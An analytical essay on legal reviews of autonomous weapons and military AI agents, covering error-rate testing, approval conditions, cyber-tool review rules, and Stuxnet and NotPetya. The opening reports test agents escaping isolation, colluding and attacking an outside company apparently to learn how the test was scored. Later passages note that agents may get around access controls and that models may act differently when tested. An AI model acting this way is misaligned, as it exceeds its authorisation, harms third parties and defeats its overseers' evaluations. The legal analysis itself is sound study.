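In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 communicated anyway and about 700 joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

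The incident makes it hard for a military lawyer to dismiss an agent's escape as far-fetched, even though these agents were not weapons and OpenAI's test environment was not a military network. A lawyer reviewing a state's cyber agent that is supposed to stay inside one enemy network should now treat leaving that network as something the agent might do in normal use.

Whether an agent that leaves its network breaks the rule on indiscriminate weapons depends on what it can do elsewhere. The US Department of Defense's *Cyber Operations* (2015), a chapter of its Law of War Manual, says international law would probably treat intrusions made "solely to acquire information" like traditional spying. On that view, a military agent that entered a civilian company's computers only to read files would probably not have attacked the company, though the agent's owners might have broken other laws. The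 chapter also says that a cyber attack comes under the same rules as bombs and missiles if it causes the same kind of physical damage. An agent that strayed into a hospital's network and shut down its ventilators could kill patients, and lawyers would readily call that an attack.

So the reviewer has to consider the agent's tools together with its boundaries. An agent that can only read files may do little physical harm outside its authorised network. But if an agent can damage machinery, the boundary may be all that protects civilians from that damage. If testers find that the agent can cross it, the reviewer can no longer rely on the boundary as evidence that the agent's effects are limited. The narrow reading would still allow the agent on a network with no physical connection to any other. The ICRC does not discuss this case, but its reasoning would count against the agent wherever users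 could not foresee which networks the agent would enter.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside testing environments. Researchers it cites say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, militaries will find it harder to satisfy the law with outside limits alone, at least for agents that work on computer networks. Reviewers would then also need evidence that an agent does not try to leave, a question much closer to alignment research than a fuel limit is. This is the best support the incident gives to the wider argument, but it does not extend to every military agent, since the underwater drone cannot get more fuel however well it reasons.

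### An agent that copies itself

The US Law of War Manual gives an example of a cyber weapon that the ban would cover, a computer virus programmed to spread and destroy uncontrollably in civilian internet systems. This case is easy to judge because the virus both spreads and destroys. Malware that spreads without destroying anything is harder to judge, and CCDCOE analyzes an example in detail.

In CCDCOE's scenario, a state writes malware that copies itself from computer to computer in search of a particular industrial controller, which several states use to automate the maintenance of military equipment. If the malware does not find the controller, it tries to spread to any connected networks and then shuts itself down on that computer. If it finds the controller, it alters the maintenance process so that the machines damage the equipment they are supposed to service. Tests show that every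 infected computer, including civilian ones, slows down significantly for a short time.

CCDCOE concludes that the state can direct this malware at a military objective, because it damages only equipment connected to that controller. Whether its effects are sufficiently limited depends on how it affects the civilian computers it spreads through. The weapon may be lawful if it only inconveniences their users, since that does not count as an attack, but it is unlawful if its spread would inevitably cause harm serious enough to count as an attack on civilian networks. The Tallinn Manual takes the same approach to malware like Stuxnet, which spread widely but damaged only specific equipment.

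The result therefore depends on how the state defines an attack. A state that counts only physical harm could approve malware that freezes thousands of civilian computers for a day, while a state with a broader definition might have to reject it. CCDCOE also tells reviewers to estimate how likely the malware is to encounter the same controller in a civilian system, since the controller is the only feature it can use to distinguish a military workshop from a civilian one.

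A kill switch, a command that stops malware from spreading further, strengthens the case for approval because it lets the state limit the effects if the malware spreads unexpectedly. CCDCOE treats an effective switch as further evidence that the malware is not indiscriminate by nature, which gives engineers a clear legal reason to build one.

Both safeguards are weaker for an AI agent that copies itself than for the malware. The malware does damage only when it meets one condition, which its developers wrote into the code and can test. An agent may decide what to do on each machine it reaches, so its behaviour on ten test machines is poorer evidence of what its thousandth copy will do. The kill switch has to reach and stop every copy, including any on a machine that has since gone offline. An agent with permission to copy itself freely would be difficult to approve even if each copy usually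 behaved well. The lawyer would have far fewer concerns about an agent that can run on only three named servers.

### A drone that misidentifies 2% of targets

The effects of a drone with a 2% error rate depend on what is around it. Suppose the drone inspects vehicles, attacks those it classifies as military, and misclassifies 2% of each kind. On a busy road, it inspects 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military. It attacks about 20 military vehicles and about 20 of the 980 civilian ones, so about half its strikes are mistakes. In an enemy assembly area with 20 military vehicles and five civilian ones, the same drone would attack a civilian vehicle about once in every ten missions.

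An army can aim this drone, and its explosions do not spread, so it is a lawful weapon on the narrow reading. A commander who sent it to the busy road would very probably launch an unlawful attack, and a reviewer could prevent that by approving it only for places with few civilians. The ICRC also regards accuracy and reliability in selecting targets as critical, so on its reading the drone should fail review if the army expects to use it on busy roads. Neither reading makes 2% lawful or unlawful in itself.

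Judges have had trouble with numerical limits of this kind. The ICTY tried the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, whose forces shelled several towns in 1995. The trial judges treated shells that landed within 200 metres of a military target as aimed at it, and counted those that fell further away as evidence of an unlawful attack. In *The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač* (2012), the appeal judges rejected the 200-metre standard because the trial judges had not shown how they derived it from the evidence, and the majority overturned the convictions. The case concerned how an army used its artillery, and the appeal judges did not set another distance that a weapons reviewer could use.

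The average also doesn't show which mistakes the drone makes. Artillery shells scatter around the aim point, so keeping civilians far enough from it protects most of them, but a drone can make mistakes anywhere it can fly. If most of its mistakes involve ambulances, the army may be unable to use it wherever ambulances are working, even though its overall score is 98%. If every drone in the fleet runs the same software, they could also all make the same mistake on the same day.

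## How much predictability and what limits a reviewer can ask for

No treaty sets a maximum error rate for weapons, and in November 2026 governments failed to agree even to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A reviewer who learns that a drone misidentifies 2% of vehicles must decide whether that is good enough, and for which places and tasks. That decision depends partly on rules that reviewers have traditionally left to commanders.

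### Rules that commanders usually apply

Three rules govern every attack. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military objectives, and proportionality forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians. The rule on precautions requires a commander to do everything feasible to reduce civilian harm, even when that harm would not be excessive.

Whether an attack is lawful often depends on facts that only someone at the scene knows. Buchan gives the example of a soldier who fires into dense woodland because she hears rustling. Her attack is probably indiscriminate if she knows nothing else, but probably not if she is crossing enemy territory and intelligence reports have warned of an ambush from that wood. The lawyer who reviewed her rifle years earlier could not have settled the question and did not need to, because a person would be there to judge.

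A commander decides to launch an autonomous drone, but its software classifies a particular lorry as military or not, using a method its developers settled months before. The state still has to comply with the rule on distinction. A lawyer who wants to know how the drone will apply that rule has to find out before the launch what it classifies as a military vehicle, what it does when the classification is uncertain, and whether it holds fire if a bus pulls up beside the target.

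Software can also make these rules harder to follow even when people make the final decision. Israel's Where's Daddy? system tracks suspected fighters to their homes, where a strike is more likely to succeed than in a tunnel or bunker. Buchan sees a clear risk that such strikes will cause excessive civilian harm, because the home may be in a crowded area and the suspect may be low-ranking. He thinks the review should require a careful estimate of civilian harm before every strike and direct commanders to consider waiting until fewer people are nearby or using a less destructive munition.

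Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, state the general principle that reviewers should restrict a system's use wherever it cannot "predictably and reliably comply" with humanitarian law. In practice, reviewers do this by attaching conditions to the approval.

### Conditions for a drone and for a network agent

Buchan describes a simple case, a driverless vehicle whose machine gun is accurate only at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather. He suggests that the reviewer give commanders a checklist so that they send the vehicle out only when it can comply with the law.

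Engineers could build the same limits into the vehicle by locking the gun above a certain speed or when a sensor detects heavy rain. The checklist costs almost nothing, but a commander has to remember it when the weather turns halfway through a mission. The lock would engage automatically, though in rain it would depend on a working sensor. A reviewer could ask for the lock, but in Buchan's example the checklist is enough.

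Governments have drafted a common list of limits. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from a United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons, would have states restrict the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system can make by itself. Operators would need a way to deactivate the system in time, and the system could not significantly change its own mission without a person's involvement. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reports that similar limits were still in the text in the group's final week of talks. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained of deleted paragraphs and last-minute changes, so the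 December draft shows what states considered but not what they finally accepted.

A reviewer does not need a new treaty to impose such limits. For a drone that attacks vehicles and an AI agent that attacks an enemy's computer network, the conditions might be:

| Condition | Drone | Network agent |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Attack only tanks and rocket launchers | Disable only air-defence servers |
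| Area | Stay inside a marked area of the map | Act only on listed machines |
| Duration | Disarm after 40 minutes | Lose all access at midnight |
| Environment | Fly only in daylight and clear weather, away from towns | Run only on networks that analysts have mapped and that no civilian service uses |
| Human approval | An operator confirms each strike | An operator approves any command that deletes data or stops a machine |
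| Ability to stop | An operator can recall it, and it disarms if it loses contact | An operator can cut its access, and every copy stops if it loses contact |
| Records | Save the images and classification behind each strike | Log every command on a server that the agent cannot alter |

The first condition is the clearest example of a legal category becoming a specification. The ICRC (2026) proposes restricting autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military "by nature", and banning those that target people. A tank is military by nature, and a camera can recognise its shape. A house becomes a military objective only if, for example, soldiers are firing from it, and it looks the same from the air an hour after they leave. The ICRC's limit would restrict a drone to targets that software has some chance of recognising. A network agent has fewer such targets, because the server that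 runs an air-defence battery may be the same model as the one that runs a hospital's booking system.

The drone's fuel supply can limit how far and how long it flies, while the agent's limits are passwords, firewalls and access lists, which a skilled agent might get around. The environment is also harder to check on a network. An officer can look at the sky before launching a drone, but last week's map of an enemy network may be wrong because an administrator has since connected a civilian supplier to it.

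Buchan lists direct human control at all times among the strict conditions a reviewer may have to impose when technical experts cannot vouch for a system. Militaries buy agents largely because agents need little supervision, so this condition would remove much of the reason for buying one. Governments are unlikely to impose it as a general rule. In September 2026 Turkey told the United Nations group that the text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control". An agent might issue thousands of harmless commands in an hour, and an operator who had to approve each one would soon stop reading them. Requiring approval only for destructive commands is more practical, but someone then has to define "destructive" in advance, and the software has to recognise such a command before carrying it out.

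The ability to stop a system also has a military drawback. If a drone disarms whenever it loses contact, an enemy can disarm it with a radio jammer, but if it continues, nobody can call it back when a school bus arrives. Stopping a network agent can also be dangerous if it is, for instance, halfway through changing the settings on a power station's controls. The reviewer therefore has to ask what state the system will be in after it stops.

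Records let investigators find out what happened in an unlawful attack, though they do not prevent one. In a 2019 post on the ICRC's law blog, the legal scholar Dustin Lewis listed sixteen points that reviewers of military AI might consider. One was whether investigators could establish a system's inputs, functions and outputs, and who had adopted them, well enough for a court to examine its use. He also suggested setting thresholds for switching a system off or reviewing it again, and limiting "improvisation". Limits on improvisation matter particularly for AI agents, which militaries value for finding ways around obstacles. For example, a reviewer could let an agent choose the order in which it uses ten approved tools but not let it write an eleventh. Lewis did not claim that the law already requires any of this.

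### From a legal limit to a number of trials

Even after setting conditions on a system's use, the reviewer must decide how often it may make mistakes under those conditions. The drone described earlier inspects 980 civilian vehicles on each patrol of a busy road. If the defence ministry accepts no more than one mistaken strike in ten patrols, the drone can misidentify only about one civilian vehicle in 10,000. The law does not supply the ministry's limit, so officials have to choose and defend it.

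Testers can estimate how much evidence this requires. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of completing *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers commonly set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*, which gives about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The result is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which they treat as the highest rate still compatible with *n* trials and no failures.

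After 100 clean trials, the drone could still fail 3% of the time. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 clean trials, or 300 days at 100 trials a day. If it fails once, the testers need about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

A drone at the limit of one failure in 10,000 would still fail about five times while inspecting 50,000 civilian vehicles, a number it would reach in only about 51 patrols. A lawyer who approves the drone on this evidence should expect some mistaken strikes and be able to explain why the approval was still lawful.

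The developer also has to do better than the stated standard. A drone with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 would have only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true failure rate of about one in 285,000. A ministry that insisted on this test would be paying for a very reliable classifier, which is the kind of demand we would expect if the argument about weapons law is right.

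But the ministry can reduce the testing by restricting where the drone is used. In the enemy assembly area, where the drone meets only five civilian vehicles per mission, a 2% error rate would also produce one mistaken strike in ten missions. Showing that the rate is below 2% takes about 150 clean trials. The restriction therefore cuts the testing by a factor of 200, while the reviewer accepts the same number of mistaken strikes per mission. An army with a deadline and a choice of uses will probably take this option, but an army that has to fight in towns cannot.

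### Why clean trials can mislead

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that test conditions resemble real use, and that the model does not change. All three assumptions can fail for military AI.

Independence is a particular problem for network agents, because testers can run thousands of simulations overnight. Suppose they complete 30,000 runs without a failure on thirty network layouts, and whether the agent fails depends almost entirely on the layout. Those runs then amount to roughly thirty independent trials, and the agent could still fail on about 10% of new layouts. Repeatedly filming the same few hundred vehicles would cause the same problem for the drone.

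Small differences between testing and use can have large effects. Suppose 1% of the drone's test scenes contain smoke, and only smoke makes it fail. The 30,000 failure-free trials include just 300 with smoke, so the drone could still fail in 1% of smoky scenes. If smoke then surrounds half the vehicles in a battle, the drone could fail once in 200 inspections, and 50,000 inspections would bring 250 failures instead of five. In Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies*, an account of an expert discussion, a speaker named Hagström says that an autonomous system becomes unpredictable outside the conditions its designers built it for. He considers perfect predictability impossible and relies on extensive testing and competent operators.

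An enemy makes this problem worse by looking for the conditions in which the drone fails. Buchan describes attackers who alter the appearance of a school bus so that a targeting system mistakes it for a military vehicle. The enemy can then trigger at will a weakness that appears once in 10,000 ordinary scenes, so the average from the trials is a poor guide to how often it will occur. Attackers may also corrupt the training data, and Goussac and Liivoja warn that a model trained on such data can misclassify targets in ways that tests under normal conditions would not reveal.

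The third assumption fails whenever developers retrain the model, because the 30,000 trials tested the previous version. The new version may behave mostly the same, but with a neural network, testers have to run it again to check. A weapon that learns during use changes before they have finished testing it. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, conclude that such systems "almost certainly cannot" undergo the testing that militaries need before fielding them. A reviewer could avoid this problem by requiring developers to freeze the model before deployment or limit what it can learn between reviews.

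Engineers can often make up for having few trials by understanding how a device works. If they know that cold makes a fuse brittle, they can test it in the cold instead of testing thousands more at room temperature. With an opaque model, they often don't know which conditions matter. Buchan says that without a sound technical explanation, a good record of distinguishing combatants from civilians "may be more luck than judgement". Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, so even very many clean trials could be misleading.

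Testing is still useful. A hundred trials can expose a drone that fails one time in five, and a well-chosen set can reveal the weather in which Buchan's vehicle becomes dangerous. But because of these problems, a reviewer should ask how the testers chose the trials before relying on the total.

### Tyres on tanks

In May 2025, lawyers and technical experts at a symposium on the future of warfare discussed a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks. An autonomous weapon's sensors no longer recognise the tanks as military objectives, so the weapon's users want a software update. Two US Army officers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describe the exercise in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. They write that forces may need to make such updates within hours, because the enemy will keep changing its methods, as both sides do in Ukraine.

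Under Army rules, a modification that substantially changes a weapon's intended use or expected effects invalidates the original legal opinion. The Army's National Security Law Division must then review the weapon again. McKee and Colclough call this central office a single point of failure that cannot keep up with innovation at the front. They also ask when retraining an approved system on new enemy tactics should require a new review.

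The update needs a review, even though it may look minor because the drone will still attack tanks. The old version's failure to attack tanks covered in tyres is a military problem that harms no civilians. The update creates a legal risk, because a model that has learned to associate tyres with tanks might attack a lorry taking old tyres to a dump. Before approving it, the reviewer needs to know how the new version treats civilian vehicles carrying tyres, which nobody had reason to check in the old version.

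Testers could replay the scenes from the original trials in an afternoon. This would be a fair check on whether the update had damaged the drone's earlier abilities, provided the developers had not trained the new version on those scenes. But the old scenes contain no tanks covered in tyres, and perhaps no tyre lorries either. If the testers quickly found pictures of forty tyre lorries and the drone classified them all correctly, it could still misclassify 7% of tyre lorries in general. Getting thousands more examples could take longer than the enemy needs to replace the tyres with something else.

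The commander can wait for better evidence, keep using a drone that misses tanks, or install the update with a tighter limit on where the drone flies. The last choice is often the quickest because an order to stay away from roads that civilians use takes effect at once, but it works only if the tanks are not on those roads.

### Proposals for faster reviews and better tests

McKee and Colclough propose three changes. Legal advisers in army units could do preliminary reviews and send them up the chain for final approval. Headquarters could approve a base system and let commanders and lawyers in the theatre of war review modifications to it. The central office could set up a board to fast-track urgent cases, with AI helping to sort them.

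All three would shorten the time cases wait for lawyers, but none would produce more test data. Buchan accepts that commanders and their legal advisers can review weapons in the field, but doubts that they will always have the technical knowledge to review AI, or access to experts who have it. The second proposal could partly meet this objection if the original approval named the tests that every retrained version must pass. A lawyer near the front would then only have to judge whether the enemy's new trick required additional tests.

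The UN group's December 2025 draft calls for realistic simulations of a weapon's use in operational environments, so that its users understand what it can and cannot do. It also calls for a new review when a modification significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. The tyre update changes how the drone identifies targets, but testers would probably have to run the new version to find out whether the change is significant.

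Reviewers also need access to data that companies hold. In the Lieber Institute's 2025 post on military AI, Goussac and Liivoja advise states to plan how they will use manufacturers' performance data, and to build legal reviews into faster procurement rather than treat them as a single step in a linear process. Their 2026 article names trade secrets, fear of liability, classification, and a shortage of reviewers who understand the technology as possible obstacles. A company's trial records could save an army months, but the reviewer would need to see the failures and test conditions as well as the final score.

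In 2015, SIPRI's *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews* said that reviews of autonomous weapons require complex procedures to test performance and assess the risk of losing control, and recommended that states share information to reduce the expense. States could share methods for testing whether an agent recognises ambulances or stops when it loses contact, without disclosing how any particular weapon performed. They will be less willing to share the scenes in which their own weapons fail, since an enemy could use those to design new disguises.

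## How weapons reviews have treated software

Much of the public record on lawyers reviewing military software concerns hacking tools. The US Air Force ordered reviews of them in 2011, fifteen years before the Pentagon's AI strategy called for agents in battle management. Hacking tools resemble AI agents in that developers change them often and their effects depend on which machines they reach. If reviewers have been strict with hacking tools, that supports the fourth premise, that they enforce the law on control for software as well as for physical weapons.

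### The American rules for cyber tools

The U.S. Air Force's *Legal Reviews of Weapons and Cyber Capabilities* (2011) required a legal review of every "cyber capability" that the service developed, bought, built or modified for use in a conflict or other military operation. The term covered any device or software meant to disrupt, weaken or destroy an adversary's computers, data or activities. An AI agent that erases an enemy's supply database fits this definition, although some states would doubt that erasing data is an attack.

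The Air Force's Judge Advocate General was responsible for the reviews but could delegate those of cyber tools to a major command's lawyers, who had to send headquarters a copy of each opinion. The General Counsel's office reviewed tools developed in special access programmes, the most closely guarded secret projects. The unit asking for a review had to supply a technical description of the tool, a plan for using it and the results of any tests or computer modelling. The sample request form also has an attachment for video of the results.

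The lawyer then had to consider whether a specific rule prohibited the tool and whether it would cause superfluous injury. The last question was whether the tool could be directed at a specific military objective "and, if not," whether it would affect soldiers and civilians without distinction. A self-copying program released inside one barracks network can be directed at a military objective, so a lawyer who read this wording literally would never reach the question of where the program spreads next. A careful lawyer could still raise the problem under the first question, which includes customary law, and the Pentagon's Law of War Manual treats an uncontrollable destructive virus as unlawful.

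The 2011 rules put questions about how a unit uses a tool "beyond the scope" of the review. The unit had to check for itself that each attack was lawful. That division of labour suits an AI agent less well than a tool that does one thing to a target someone has chosen, because the agent may choose among targets after the unit's lawyer has finished checking the attack.

The rules also excluded software "solely intended" to provide access to an adversary's computers for collecting data. An agent that breaks into a network and copies files would therefore need no review, but it would need one if it also had permission to delete them. Whether an agent capable of both needed review would depend heavily on the intended use that the unit wrote down.

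The U.S. Air Force's *The Law of War* (2018) replaced these rules. It classifies cyber capabilities as neither weapons nor non-lethal weapons, but still requires lawyers to review them. Air Force lawyers therefore do not have to decide whether code is a weapon before they review it. The Pentagon could likewise explicitly require reviews of software that recommends targets, which would avoid much of the argument over decision-support systems.

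The 2018 rules are narrower in other respects. They exclude tools that the Air Force uses only inside Defense Department networks, so a defensive agent that can shut down a base's servers needs no weapons review, however little supervision it has. They also exempt tools that Air Force investigators use for law enforcement or counterintelligence. The 2011 test for an indiscriminate tool covered any effect, but the 2018 test covers only "damage, or a significant adverse effect". A worm that slows thousands of civilian computers for an afternoon is more likely to pass the newer test.

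The change that matters most for AI agents is an exception for minor modifications. An update to a reviewed cyber tool needs no new review if it is necessary to deploy, operate, control or recover the tool and does not change its "intended effects". This works for a patch that lets a program run on a newer operating system. But a supplier might also replace the language model inside an agent because the old one no longer runs on the military's servers. That update is arguably necessary to deploy the agent and keeps its intended effects the same, but the new model may make different mistakes. An office in a hurry could still call the update minor, because the exception doesn't require it to consider unintended behaviour, which is where the danger comes from.

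Two other provisions of the 2018 rules give lawyers some influence over design. Lawyers may comment on problems with a tool's use if those problems "may affect an investment decision", so they can warn the people paying for it that commanders will seldom be able to use it. They may also receive the results of a technical evaluation that the Defense Department requires for network-attack tools. The instruction requiring that evaluation dates from April 2010, more than a year before the Air Force brought cyber tools under legal review. The Pentagon was already asking engineers for assurance about its attack software, so a tool's reliable behavior is not by itself evidence that lawyers demanded it.

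The U.S. Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019), which replaced its 1979 regulation, covers a cyber capability only if it constitutes a cyber weapon or cyber weapon system, so someone in the Army must first decide whether it does. The regulation also covers off-the-shelf and rapid purchases, so a commercial supplier cannot avoid review by selling a finished product or selling it quickly. Requests for review go to the National Security Law Division, which McKee and Colclough called a single point of failure, or to another office that the Army's senior lawyer chooses.

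### Rule 110 and the practice of Germany and Australia

Outside the United States, the usual reference is Rule 110 of *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, the 2017 edition of the expert restatement of cyber law. Its first part requires every state to ensure that its cyber means of warfare comply with the law of armed conflict, and its second part repeats the Article 36 duty for parties to the Protocol. The experts disagreed about how formal the review has to be, but CCDCOE reports that a majority thought a state could satisfy the general duty by asking a legal adviser at the relevant level of command. On that view, a review may consist only of an officer's advice to a commander, with no committee and perhaps no test report.

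The experts would require a new review after "significant changes" to a tool, but not after minor ones that don't change its operational effects. Vestner and Borgesano recommend the same standard for AI but concede that the boundary is hard to draw in practice. This standard suits AI agents better than the Air Force's because it covers a tool's actual effects, not only those its developers intend. Someone still has to test an update before deciding whether it needs a new review.

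Vestner and Borgesano also write that weapons reviews do not cover tools meant for use below the threshold of armed conflict. This excludes a lot, since states often hack one another in peacetime. The Air Force's phrase "or other military operation" is broader and could cover some of these tools. To fill the gap, experts have proposed "software reviews" and "operational legal reviews," which would let lawyers examine a program without first deciding whether it is a weapon or whether a war is under way.

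Germany accepts that every new means or method of cyber warfare needs a review. Its 2021 position paper, which CCDCOE quotes, says that any limits a review identifies should be a basis for planning operations. For tools built to attack one target, the review often overlaps with that planning. Vestner and Borgesano think this overlap could be a model for AI.

A lawyer who reviews a tool for a specific operation knows the target, the network and the date, and does not have to imagine every place the tool might go. But that lawyer works to the operation's timetable. The easiest remedy for a badly behaved agent will be to narrow the operation, because nobody is likely to retrain a model the week before an attack. A review at the design stage would give developers more time to improve the agent itself.

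Australia's plan to review autonomous weapons throughout their lives would involve lawyers at that earlier stage. The 2024 guide behind the plan, as quoted by Buchan, also describes a middle result in which a reviewer can find a weapon "generally lawful" and attach "employment considerations" for its users. Cyber Daily, an Australian trade publication, reports that the country's armed forces also require a written record whenever responsibility for an AI system passes from one officer to another, for example when it moves from the buyers to the unit that will use it. Such a record could help keep the conditions of an approval in force after the handover.

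### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Lawyers can't tell from written rules how strict reviewers are, so they often look for clues in the software itself. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged it.

In *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), Nicolas Falliere, Liam O Murchu and Eric Chien of the security company Symantec analyzed the code of the Stuxnet worm. They found that it looked for a particular type of Siemens industrial controller. One part of the code then checked whether the controller was running at least 33 frequency converters (devices that set the speed of motors) from either of two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian. It interfered with the motors only if they were also running within a certain range of speeds. The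 worm would erase itself from a USB stick after the stick had infected three computers, and it was set to stop spreading on 24 June 2012.

These limits did not work equally well. By the end of September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran. The three-computer limit applied to each USB stick, and the worm could also copy itself across local networks, so every newly infected machine could pass it on. The check for the target did protect the other computers' owners. When the worm found no matching equipment, it left their industrial processes alone, although they still had to remove it.

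Richard Clarke, who had advised three American presidents on counter-terrorism and cyber security, told Smithsonian magazine in 2012 that Stuxnet felt as though a team of Washington lawyers had written or governed it. He had sat through many meetings in which government lawyers went over proposals for covert action, and the lawyers always wanted to limit the effects.

Clarke was inferring from the code, and he had left government in 2003. The lawyers he remembered advised on whether to approve one secret operation, while a weapons reviewer decides whether a force can lawfully use a weapon at all. The need for secrecy would also explain every limit he noticed. A worm that broke machinery around the world would have attracted attention within days, and the saboteurs needed months inside Natanz. Because secrecy and the law required much the same engineering, we cannot tell from the code which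 of them its developers had in mind.

NotPetya had no comparable check. On 27 June 2017 attackers released it through the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used to file their taxes. The malware stole passwords, exploited a flaw in Windows to move between computers, and scrambled their data. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their files by paying. It spread from the Ukrainian offices of international companies to their networks elsewhere. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military in February 2018, and Russia denied responsibility.

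Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that the White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The drug company Merck lost about $870 million, FedEx's European subsidiary $400 million, the French manufacturer Saint-Gobain $384 million and the shipping company Maersk $300 million. Those four firms account for almost a fifth of the total.

The attackers could have been more selective. The security company ESET found that they had earlier hidden a back door in M.E.Doc that collected the official registration number of each business using the software. They could therefore have identified each organisation they were inside and written the malware to act only against chosen ones. That would not have made the attack lawful if the chosen organisations were civilian.

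The contrast between Stuxnet and NotPetya does not show that legal review makes software more careful. Russia is a party to the Protocol and the United States and Israel are not, so if the attributions are right, the careful program came from states with no obligation under Article 36 and the reckless one from a state that had it. No review of either program is public. Russian lawyers may never have seen NotPetya, or they may have objected and been overruled, or approved it on the theory that scrambling data is not an attack.

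Stuxnet shows that engineers in the late 2000s could build malware that recognised its target and did little harm elsewhere, so it is feasible to build such a check if a reviewer asks for one. But Stuxnet's developers specified the target's characteristics exactly in advance. If an AI agent instead judges for itself whether it has found the right network, reviewers would need evidence of how often it is wrong.

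### Whether reviewers have changed any software

The public record on bullets includes the withdrawal of an approval for the US Army's 6.8 mm cartridge. The equivalent for software would be a file showing that lawyers had rejected a program or sent it back to its developers.

The New York Times reported in 2009 that the Pentagon and American intelligence agencies had planned a cyber attack on Iraq's financial system before the 2003 invasion, to freeze Saddam Hussein's money and leave him unable to pay his troops. Officials never approved it, because they feared that the effects would spread to banks in other countries. The same concern underlies the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can limit. But senior officials were weighing a political and economic risk, and nothing in the account suggests that a weapons review required them to stop the attack or that engineers went on to build a more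 contained version.

Secrecy makes the shortage of cases hard to interpret. If a lawyer persuaded developers to add a target check, the public would see only the improved program, not the draft that failed review. Nor would the public learn that a lawyer had approved a dangerous program after a cursory review. The lack of published rejections is therefore weak evidence that reviewers are lenient, but supporters of the fourth premise also have to rely on written procedures and on what reviewers say about their own work.

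Governments could release more without revealing how a weapon performs. The MatchKing opinion is public and describes the trials and the reasoning. For cyber tools, a state might publish only how many its lawyers reviewed in a year and how many they approved, restricted or returned to the developers. Those figures would be of little use to an enemy, and they would be better evidence about the fourth premise than written procedures are.

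### Reviews of AI software

Governments have been more willing to discuss their methods. The UK Ministry of Defence described a forum in 2015 at which fourteen states compared how they review weapons, with some sessions open to academics, procurement teams and defence companies. Australia has since sponsored three meetings on autonomous weapons, the first in Sydney in March 2023. The Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* recounts that, before the Sydney meeting, researchers drew eighteen discussion points from states' submissions to the United Nations talks. The points included the independence of reviewers and the changes that should trigger a fresh review. The participants turned the points into a list of good practices.

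Some participants at that meeting, whose report Buchan quotes, said that soldiers using an autonomous weapon and their legal advisers need to know the conditions under which reviewers approved it, such as the expected threat and the chain of command. Otherwise they cannot tell when they have gone beyond what the review covered. For an AI agent, these conditions might include the model version and the list of tools. If they stay in a classified file at the ministry, a unit could connect the agent to a new database without realising that the approval no longer covers it.

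Experts from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States attended the second meeting, in April 2024. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja et al., 2024) describes these eight states as a "like-minded" community and says that weapons review remains "far from universal". Government experts presented their national methods, and the group discussed the security of autonomous weapons, the role of industry and how far states can share information. China, Russia and Israel were not represented, so the meeting is weak evidence of how much of the world's military AI goes through review.

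The Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security helped Australia hold the third meeting, in Geneva in March 2025. According to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), government experts again described their practice on the first day, this time covering AI-enabled capabilities more specifically. The institute also runs an online legal review portal, which hosts Australia's 2024 guide. These efforts make it easier for a state with no review procedure to copy one. However, they are evidence only about methods, because a ministry can publish an excellent guide even if its lawyers approve every weapon they review.

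Goussac and Liivoja observe that militaries have used software for decades "without significant concerns regarding legality". The software may have been harmless, since most of it did arithmetic or relayed messages, or few lawyers may have examined it. Either way, reviewers come to AI agents with less experience of software than the long history of weapons reviews might suggest. In the United States, some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior Pentagon officials, separately from the legal review.

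Limited technical knowledge is another weakness in reviews. Buchan cites SIPRI researchers who think reviewers need a good grasp of computer science, robotics, biotechnology and neuroscience. Few lawyers know all of these fields, so they depend on engineers to explain the test results. Vestner and Borgesano suggest using cyber ranges, closed networks where militaries practise attacks, to produce evidence for reviews, but warn that simulations rarely replicate reality. The Air Force delegates cyber reviews to major commands, and Germany reviews tools during planning. Both practices bring lawyers closer to the operation, but could also take them further from the few specialists who can tell when a test is inadequate.

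Reviewers also depend for much of their performance data on suppliers, who have an interest in the result. Justin McClelland, the former British reviewer, warned in 2003 that sellers "may well make impressive assertions" about a weapon's accuracy and even its legality. A buyer can check a missile's accuracy by firing a few and measuring where they land. The buyer can also run an AI agent, but without the training data and the record of earlier failures, it will not know which situations to test.

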